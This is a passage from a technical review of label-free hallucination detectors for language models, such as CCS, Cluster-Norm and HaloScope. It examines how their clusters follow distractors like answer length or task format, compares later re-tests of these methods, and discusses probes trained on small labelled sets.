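Most of these experiments use film reviews, topics or maths problems, with two fixed labels and equal numbers of each. They don't measure how often a clustering of hallucinated answers goes wrong. Such a clustering is probably more vulnerable to distractors, because plain clustering uses a single answer to each question, with no subtraction that might remove them. Lee and colleagues also found that truth accounts for little of the variance.

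Real distractors also differ from "Banana" in that they often correlate with truth. A detector that has learned one can therefore still score fairly well, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

The clearest example is the format of the task. RAGTruth mixes question answering, summaries and a task in which the model turns structured data into text. LLaMA-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text responses, compared with 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* tested a rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. The rule had an AUROC of 0.71, about the same as SAPLMA's 0.70 and not far below the 0.73 to 0.75 of ReDeEP, a detector based on how the model uses the source text. Within the data-to-text task, the token-level version of ReDeEP scored only 0.40.

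A linear probe could also identify the data-to-text task from one hidden state with an AUROC of 1.0. A clustering that separated RAGTruth responses by format alone would therefore look competitive with published detectors.

Answer length is another property the groups are likely to follow instead of truth. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple rules based on the length of a model's answers often match or beat more sophisticated detectors, including semantic entropy. So a group of long answers might contain more errors than a group of short ones, but this relationship could disappear if someone asks the model to be brief.

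*The Illusion of Progress* labels refusals to answer as hallucinations. Replies such as "I don't know" closely resemble each other, so they could easily form their own cluster. A detector that found only this cluster would score above chance on such labels without detecting any false statements.

The groups can also follow topic, as in the earlier two-topic example, and mixing data sources makes this worse. When Canavan and colleagues combined maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, CCS separated the texts largely by dataset.

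Clustering might still fail even if every distractor were removed. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) finds that hallucinations arising from misleading correlations in the training data are often confident, and that common detectors miss them, including detectors that read the model's internal states. The hidden states may contain little truth signal for clustering to find in these cases.

### Cluster-Norm: clustering to remove the distractors

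Laurito and colleagues turn the problem into part of the solution. If clustering finds the most prominent feature, one can use it to find the distractor first and then remove it. Their method, Cluster-Norm, works on contrast pairs:

1. Average the two hidden states in each pair.
2. Cluster these averages.
3. Within each cluster, centre and rescale the "Yes" states and the "No" states separately.
4. Train an unsupervised probe, such as CCS or the principal-component split, on the adjusted states.

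Step 2 uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions and chooses the number of clusters itself. In the film-review experiment, a successful clustering puts the "Banana" pairs in one cluster and the "Shed" pairs in another. Step 3 then subtracts d_B from the differences in the first cluster and d_S from those in the second, so the added word no longer separates the two clusters.

Clustering the averages protects the truth signal. In the simplified model of contrast pairs, truth adds s·t to the "Yes" state and subtracts it from the "No" state, so it cancels in the average:

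(h_yes + h_no)/2 = topic + (a + b)/2 + noise.

The clusters therefore can't depend on which answer is correct. Each cluster should contain some questions where "Yes" is correct and some where "No" is, so centring preserves what distinguishes the two kinds. Clustering the differences instead could put all the "Yes" questions in one cluster, and step 3 would then erase the signal.

The results for Mistral-7B were:

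| Distractor | Probe | Ordinary centring | Cluster-Norm | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random words | principal-component split | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | principal-component split | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

These accuracies are for the review's sentiment. Cluster-Norm recovers most of the accuracy lost to the random words but remains at least 0.13 below the supervised probe. With Alice's opinion, it helps CCS but barely changes the principal-component split. Across six models, the benefit was generally smaller for Alice's opinion than for random words, and the method made the Alice results worse for Phi-2. The distraction was also weaker than in Chinchilla, and only a few of the Mistral CCS probes followed Alice's opinion.

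Centring removes more of the truth signal when a cluster is unbalanced. Suppose "Yes" is correct for 90% of the questions in a cluster. The average of s is then 0.8, and centring leaves only 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the variance that truth contributes in a balanced cluster. If "Yes" is correct for every question, centring removes all of it. Such imbalance could easily occur in hallucination detection, where the question would be "Is this answer true?" and a cluster might cover a subject the model knows very well.

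### The model's knowledge and a simulated speaker's

Cluster-Norm made no real difference in the experiment that varied the instructions, where the plain prompt still did worse than the others. Laurito and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish what the model knows from what a speaker it is simulating would say.

A character's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. If Alice thinks a statement is true, she presumably thinks its negation is false, so her beliefs satisfy the same loss. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent many such points of view, including those of political groups, cultures and famous people, because this helps them predict internet text. Adding more rules of logic wouldn't rule out these points of view. They also doubt that there are few enough truth-like features to list them all and pick the right one.

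Hallucination detection may not require finding what the model represents as true. A direction that tracked a reliable expert's opinions would work just as well. The risk is that the direction tracks popular opinion instead, and so labels as true the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests.

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Canavan and colleagues tried Cluster-Norm on their maths problems with a professor's opinion and found no appreciable improvement. This is probably because the professor names a different number in each problem, so agreement with the first solution is worded differently every time. By contrast, "Alice thinks it is positive" appears word for word in half of the prompts, which forms an obvious cluster.

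They also combined many directions. In one version, they weighted each of the top 128 or 256 principal components by how well it separated true from false on an easy labelled task, comparing the sizes of numbers. On the political statements, the labels from every method except ensembles of principal components matched political leaning better than correctness. But no method did well across all the tests.

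Schouten and Bloem leave the distractors in and compute a list of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the two states in a pair lie on opposite sides. One large eigenvalue followed by much smaller ones suggests that the pairs differ in one main way. Several of similar size suggest that they differ in more than one, as with COPA. The user can then see that there are several directions to choose from, but the eigenvalues don't show which one is truth, and even a single large eigenvalue could belong to a distractor.

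### Checks for a wrong feature

Canavan and colleagues warn that these failures can go unnoticed, because people use unsupervised methods where they have no labels to test the results. Several checks for these failures need few or no labels.

**A simple classifier can test whether the groups follow surface features.** It predicts each answer's group from its length, topic, question format and whether it is a refusal, and is scored on held-out answers. Some success is normal, since these features often correlate with truth. But if length alone predicts the groups with an AUROC of 0.95, the groups almost certainly separate long answers from short ones. One can then cluster again among answers of similar length. If the classifier fails to predict the groups, that rules out only the features it was given.

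One check is to reword the instructions, recompute the hidden states and cluster again. If the two groupings agree on only 60% of the answers, even with the group names matched as well as possible, they can't both match the truth on more than 80%. High agreement is less informative, because rewording the instructions can also leave the answers' topic and length unchanged. It also helps to add a distractor to the prompt, such as two random words or a stated opinion. If the groups start to follow the distractor, whatever they followed before was not very prominent.

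Wide disagreement between **random seeds** suggests that several features compete. Schouten and Bloem ran CCS with 30 seeds on hidden states taken at the answer word in SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and got accuracies from 49% to 90%. On the statements about cities, every seed gave about 99%. Keeping only the run with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did, hides this disagreement and may not select a run that follows truth. Agreement between seeds is weak evidence that the groups follow truth, because k-means reliably grouped by "Banana" and "Shed", and the principal-component split gives essentially the same result every time.

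Replacing the word that changes a statement's truth can help show whether a probe is following truth. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) replaced "not" in negated statements with the meaningless string "ttt". In models that had separated harmful from safe statements well, this made the separation worse, as it should, because "ttt" doesn't negate anything. A user could do the same with factual statements. If a probe still treats "Jeddah is ttt the capital" as a denial of "Jeddah is the capital", it is probably reacting to the extra word.

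When only a few answers can be labelled, the most useful test compares right and wrong answers to the same question. It involves sampling several answers per question and finding 50 questions for which the model gave both a right and a wrong answer of similar length. Topic and question format are then the same within each pair, so a detector that relies on them would rank the wrong answer as more suspect about half of the time, give or take 7 percentage points. Ranking 35 of the 50 pairs correctly would be good evidence that the detector uses something other than topic or format. It could still be following the model's own opinion of the answer, as Lu found even supervised probes can, so the pairs should include some wrong answers that the model rates as correct.

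## How the detectors do in later tests

HaloScope's original AUROCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.94. Later papers that use it as a baseline mostly report values between 0.5 and 0.7. Part of the drop comes from changes to the method or the data, so the lower figures need as much checking as the original ones.

### A comparison of 22 methods

The worst results for label-free detectors come from a May 2026 comparison by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, which covers 22 detection methods, six datasets and twelve open-weight models. But they ran all 22 methods on only one model, Llama-3.3-70B. On the other eleven, they ran two supervised probes, a variant of one of them, and SelfCheckGPT, and used just two datasets. They write that label-free detectors fail "regardless of architecture", but they tested HaloScope and MIND only on Llama-3.3-70B.

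Their main concern is that the text in some datasets reveals which answers are correct. HaluEval, for example, pairs correct answers with wrong ones that ChatGPT was asked to write. If the prompt includes these answers, a detector can succeed by learning how the two kinds are worded.

To measure the risk, they built a baseline that never looks inside the model. It turns each text into a list of word weights, where a word counts for more if it is frequent in that text and rare in others. The similarity of two texts with weights a and b is

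a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. This word-overlap score alone reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's supervised probe, DRIFT, uses the changes in the hidden state between four upper layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

The baseline's published formula compares the hallucinated answer with the reference answer. Both answers to a question would then get the same score, and the AUROC would be 0.5. The code presumably compares the answer under test with the reference instead. The baseline would then have access to the correct answer, which no real detector has, and its AUROC of 0.98 would be less surprising.

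Still, the artefact is real. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) reports that HaluEval's faithful answers are mostly short names, while its hallucinated ones are long sentences. Counting the words in the answer gives an AUROC of 0.970 without a reference. Chen and colleagues, who built TRIVIA+, fine-tuned a detector that reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval. The same kind of detector reached only 0.671 on RAGTruth's question-answering part and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, where the models had not been told to make mistakes.

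K-means would probably split HaluEval's answers into short and long ones. Because answer length is correlated with the hallucination labels in HaluEval, this split would look like an excellent hallucination detector.

### HaloScope beside a supervised probe

These are some of the AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
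| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| MIND | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| SAPLMA (supervised) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT (supervised) | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| word overlap | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | – | 0.77 |

HaloScope did no better than guessing on five datasets. SAPLMA did well on HaluBench and fairly well on TruthfulQA, but it also failed on RAGTruth.

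However, the HaloScope row may describe a different method from the original HaloScope. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that HaloScope scores an answer by its reconstruction error, the squared length of the part that the top principal components leave out. The original score measures how far the answer lies along those components, so the two scores can rank answers in opposite orders.

The three invented answers in the HaloScope section, A, B and C, have centred vectors (−2, 1), (−2, −1) and (4, 0). With only the first component kept, HaloScope's score is 19.6 for A and B and 78.4 for C, while the reconstruction error is 1 for A and B and 0 for C. C is therefore the most suspect answer by HaloScope's score but the least suspect by reconstruction error. The description also leaves out the classifier that HaloScope trains on its pseudo-labels.

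The comparison also changes other label-free methods. Its version of MIND gets pseudo-labels from an entropy threshold instead of from Wikipedia. Its version of IRIS consists only of asking the model whether the answer is right, with no trained probe.

In one sentence of the main text, Hussain and Kantarcioglu mention an April 2026 re-run with "corrected official code" and call it decisive. They don't specify in the appendices which methods they re-ran, what they corrected, or whether the scores in the table come from the re-run. Until someone can check this, the HaloScope row is weak evidence of how well HaloScope performs.

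Even a faithful copy of the detector would have done poorly, because four of the six datasets contain equal numbers of hallucinated and truthful answers. In the earlier calculation, squared distance from the average doesn't help tell the two apart when they are equally common.

SAPLMA's 0.54 on HaluEval is also odd, and something may have gone wrong in that run. A supervised probe should easily tell a short name from a long sentence, and DRIFT scored 0.96 on the same test using the same model.

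### Disagreements within the comparison

Several of the paper's numbers conflict with each other:

| Result | One place | Another place |
|---|---|---|
| five label-free or weakly supervised baselines on HaluBench | 0.49–0.62, "near-chance" | 0.31–0.67 |
| all methods on RAGTruth | 0.43–0.57 | 0.39–0.78 |
| word overlap on HaluBench | about 0.50 | 0.77 |
| DRIFT on MedHallu | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| DRIFT on HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.91 and 0.64 |
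| a self-supervised probe on HaluEval | 0.54 | 0.97 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also classify TruthfulQA as a dataset with the answer in the prompt, but in the appendices they describe it as one where the model answers freely.

The HaluBench conflict affects HaloScope directly. A fifth of each dataset was held out for testing, which is 100 answers here. With that many answers, the score from guessing would have a standard error of about 0.06, so 0.67 is roughly three standard errors above chance. The published confidence intervals are too narrow for 100 answers and fit the full 500 better. If all 500 were used, a score of 0.67 would be even less likely to come from guessing.

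But HaloScope may not have detected hallucinations on HaluBench either. *FlashAttention with Statistics* shows that 10,000 of the benchmark's 14,900 answers come from HaluEval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat HaluBench as one of their two clean datasets, but about two-thirds of it seems to come from HaluEval, the dataset they trust least. A simple classifier given only the words of the answer reaches 0.842 on the whole benchmark. Answer length could explain HaloScope's 0.67 and part of SAPLMA's 0.91.

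On RAGTruth, the paper's other clean dataset, a probe that measures how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled answers scores 0.78 in the paper's own table. This contradicts the paper's claim that no method works on that dataset.

Llama-3.3-70B also didn't write the RAGTruth answers. Chen and colleagues list the six models that did, including GPT-4 and Llama-2, so the comparison tested a model reading other models' text. In *OpenHalDet*, four newer models wrote their own answers to RAGTruth's prompts. On those answers, SAPLMA scored between 0.70 and 0.78, and HaloScope scored between 0.57 and 0.61. Detecting hallucinations in RAGTruth therefore doesn't look impossible, though differences between its task formats might account for some of SAPLMA's success.

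### The re-test on prepared answers

Lee and colleagues published another re-test in August 2026. They used the official code for HaloScope and TSV, and averaged over three models of about 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Labels used | TruthfulQA | HaluEval dialogue | FaithDial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | none | 0.564 | 0.519 | 0.528 | 0.537 |
| HaloScope | none | 0.576 | 0.658 | 0.584 | 0.606 |
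| asking the model if the answer is true | none | 0.621 | 0.812 | 0.548 | 0.660 |
| TSV | some | 0.812 | 0.677 | 0.642 | 0.710 |
| regularised logistic regression | all | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

Asking the model directly beat HaloScope on two of the three datasets and on average. TSV scored close to its original 0.842 on TruthfulQA but not on the dialogue datasets, for which Lee and colleagues had to adapt its pseudo-labelling.

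Lee and colleagues tested HaloScope and TSV only on right and wrong answers prepared in advance, while both methods are meant for answers that the model generates. They say that this is outside the methods' intended setting, and that they don't question the published scores within it. Prepared pairs are also likely to contain similar numbers of right and wrong answers, which again is bad for HaloScope.

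The supervised score may be just as specific to this setting. Length alone scored at most 0.61 on these datasets, so it doesn't explain the supervised score, but the wrong answers were written on purpose and could still differ from the right ones in style. In the next tests, which use answers that models generate themselves, supervised probes do much worse. The gap of 0.35 between HaloScope and logistic regression is therefore a poor estimate of how much performance a user would lose without labels.

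### Tests on generated answers

Ye and colleagues give the closest comparison with the original experiments. They used the same four datasets, had two newer models generate the answers, and compared HaloScope with an ordinary linear probe trained on labels:

| Dataset | Llama-3-8B: HaloScope | Llama-3-8B: linear probe | Qwen2.5-7B: HaloScope | Qwen2.5-7B: linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.668 | 0.707 | 0.697 | 0.680 |
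| TriviaQA | 0.653 | 0.745 | 0.644 | 0.651 |
| CoQA | 0.658 | 0.693 | 0.619 | 0.673 |
| TydiQA-GP | 0.741 | 0.706 | 0.662 | 0.715 |
| Average | 0.680 | 0.713 | 0.655 | 0.680 |

HaloScope and the supervised probe both score well below their original results here, and HaloScope trails the probe by only 0.02 to 0.03 on average. SAPLMA does slightly better, at 0.732 and 0.700. TSV averages 0.665 and 0.637, below HaloScope, and CCS averages only 0.588 and 0.516.

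It is unclear how many labels HaloScope used in this test. Ye and colleagues write that they ran all the trained baselines under full supervision, but HaloScope has no standard supervised form, so they may have used more labels than usual to choose its settings.

The test labels probably explain some of the drop. Ye and colleagues used a large language model to judge the answers, and it agreed with a person on 99% of a sample of 100. BLEURT, the similarity score used for HaloScope's original labels, agreed on 65%. But random labelling errors would have lowered the original scores, so BLEURT could have inflated them only if HaloScope made some of the same errors, for example because both were biased against wordy answers.

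**A wider set of tasks.** *OpenHalDet* covers 17 datasets, again with answers from the tested models. Averaging its published scores over all 17 gives:

| Model | CCS | HaloScope | Perplexity | MIND | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.574 | 0.614 | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.784 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.567 | 0.614 | 0.664 | 0.755 | 0.745 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.603 | 0.585 | 0.648 | 0.742 | 0.757 |
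| Qwen3-14B | 0.604 | 0.579 | 0.685 | 0.757 | 0.733 |

HaloScope scores 0.13 to 0.17 below SAPLMA in this test, even though the benchmark's version of HaloScope uses labels to choose its settings. It also does worse than perplexity, a measure of how improbable the answer is under the model, on all four models. This second result is more worrying because perplexity needs no labels or training.

The benchmark's different choice of layer and token, described earlier, may explain part of this. Careless testing of HaloScope seems an unlikely explanation, since its lead author coauthored both this benchmark and the paper by Ye and colleagues.

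MIND does surprisingly well, about level with SAPLMA. If this version learned only from Wikipedia continuations, as the original does, its result would be the best label-free one in any of these comparisons. But it also scored 0.88 to 0.92 on a task that requires the model to call software tools, which has little in common with Wikipedia. I would want to know which labels it trained on before relying on that result.

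*HALT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports much better scores for HaloScope. Across four question-answering datasets and three models, HaloScope's AUROC ranges from 0.67 to 0.86 and averages 0.77. Semantic entropy averages 0.76, and the paper's supervised probe on the answer's hidden states averages 0.85. HaloScope beats that probe in two of the twelve combinations of dataset and model.

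In one of those cases, LLaMA-2 answered only 15% of MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions correctly, yet HaloScope scored 0.796. The raw distance score should tend to reverse when most answers are false, so either labels helped to choose the settings or the hidden states are arranged differently than in the simple picture.

The scores need some caution because the 77.40% for LLaMA-2 on TriviaQA is identical to the figure in the original HaloScope paper, so Bhatnagar and colleagues may have copied it instead of running the method. Their paper also reads like an unfinished draft, with "xxx" in place of one result. But there is no obvious source from which they could have copied the other eleven scores, and the TriviaQA scores for the Qwen and Gemma models were 0.855 and 0.765, about as good as the original results or better.

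*SpanUQ* (2026) lists an average of 0.820 for HaloScope, but that number comes from an ordinary supervised probe, a logistic regression trained on the principal components of hidden states from about 17,000 labelled sequences. The result therefore offers no further support for HaloScope.

HaloScope's scores are about as high as the originals in one later paper and lower in the others. I expect it to score between 0.6 and 0.7 on a new set of generated questions and answers, with a fair chance of doing better on short factual questions.

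### Labelling 100 to 200 answers instead

HaloScope already needs about 100 labelled answers to choose its settings. The obvious alternative is to train a probe on those answers directly.

With 200 answers and 4,096 coordinates, an ordinary logistic probe can fit the training labels perfectly and still do badly on new answers. Regularisation limits this by penalising large weights. The probe minimises

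½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ℓᵢ,

where w is the list of weights, ℓᵢ is the cross-entropy loss on answer i, and a small C makes the penalty matter more. Lee and colleagues found that C = 0.001 worked best on their full datasets. With only 200 answers the best value might be different.

They also tried a stricter limit, partial least squares discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to find a few directions in the hidden state. With two classes, the first direction is the truth direction, and each further one captures label-related variation that the earlier ones missed. A logistic probe then uses only the answer's positions along these directions.

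Three such directions did better than logistic regression on the whole hidden state with up to 200 labels, but worse with 500 or more. So someone with 100 to 200 labelled answers should probably start with the low-dimensional version.

A rough calculation shows why so few labels can be useful. Suppose true and false answers are D = 1.5 standard deviations apart along one direction, with equal noise in d = 100 directions. The direction estimated from n labelled answers, half of them true, has a squared cosine with the correct direction of about

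D² / (D² + 4d/n).

The AUROC along the estimated direction is then:

| Labelled answers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 0.78 |
| 500 | 0.82 |
| unlimited | 0.86 |

Hidden states don't have equal noise in 100 directions, so these figures don't predict results for a real model. But even a crude probe can use labels to favor the truth direction over a topic direction with more variance, and clustering has no basis for doing so.

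Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained probes on random samples of TruthfulQA answers, drawing ten samples at each size. SAPLMA and DRIFT came close to their best performance with 250 labels. In a related test, the performance of the best single method changed little beyond 130 labels. On HaluBench, 20 labels were enough, but that may just be because the labels can be predicted from length.

On TruthfulQA, the semi-supervised version of FLaG, Ye and colleagues' detector, should need about 100 labelled answers for training and another 100 for validation. It scored 0.725 with Llama-3 and 0.706 with Qwen2.5, compared with 0.668 and 0.697 for HaloScope. These leads are small for a test set of about 200 answers, and FLaG also uses unlabelled answers. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of HaloScope and a regularised probe using the same 100 labels.

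The labels should come from the kind of question that the detector will face. Lee and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and used 500 labelled answers to adapt them to another. The adapted probes had an average AUROC of 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Bhatnagar and colleagues are more positive about transfer. Their probes mostly scored between 0.75 and 0.93 on datasets they hadn't been trained on, but all four datasets ask factual questions without a passage, and moving between trivia sets is probably easier than moving from trivia to dialogue.

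A researcher can also use a small labelled set to test a detector by cross-validation, repeatedly training it on most of the labelled answers and testing it on the rest until every answer has been used for testing. With 200 answers, the resulting AUROC would still be uncertain by several hundredths, but it would reveal a detector that did no better than chance.

### Models and tasks that remain untested

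The largest models in the comparisons by Lee and colleagues and by Hussain and Kantarcioglu have 70 to 72 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues note that nobody has checked whether the simple pattern they found holds in models with more than 400 billion.

There is little evidence on models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu included two such models, and SAPLMA scored 0.71 and 0.73 on TruthfulQA. They didn't run HaloScope or MIND on either. Anyone building a detector for these models has to choose between the hidden states of the reasoning and those of the final answer, and the label-free methods don't specify which to use.

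The detectors have been tested on several tasks, with mostly poor results. In *OpenHalDet*, HaloScope scored 0.64 to 0.70 on maths problems, 0.57 to 0.62 on tool calls, 0.51 to 0.65 on code and 0.52 to 0.54 on summaries. The tool-call tests don't cover agents that work through many steps, where an early error could affect every later step. The multilingual results come from multiple-choice questions, so free-form answers in other languages are largely untested too.

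Chen and colleagues found that every detector they tried did worse when the source text exceeded 5,000 characters. The F1 of their fine-tuned detector fell from 0.725 on texts under 1,000 characters to 0.504 on texts over 5,000. They also tested ReDeEP, which uses the model's internals, but it couldn't process 14–22% of the responses because the texts were too long. They didn't test HaloScope or any form of hidden-state clustering.

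Neither the original paper nor any of these comparisons varies the share of hallucinated answers, so it is still unclear whether HaloScope's poor results on balanced datasets come from the balance or from the hidden states.
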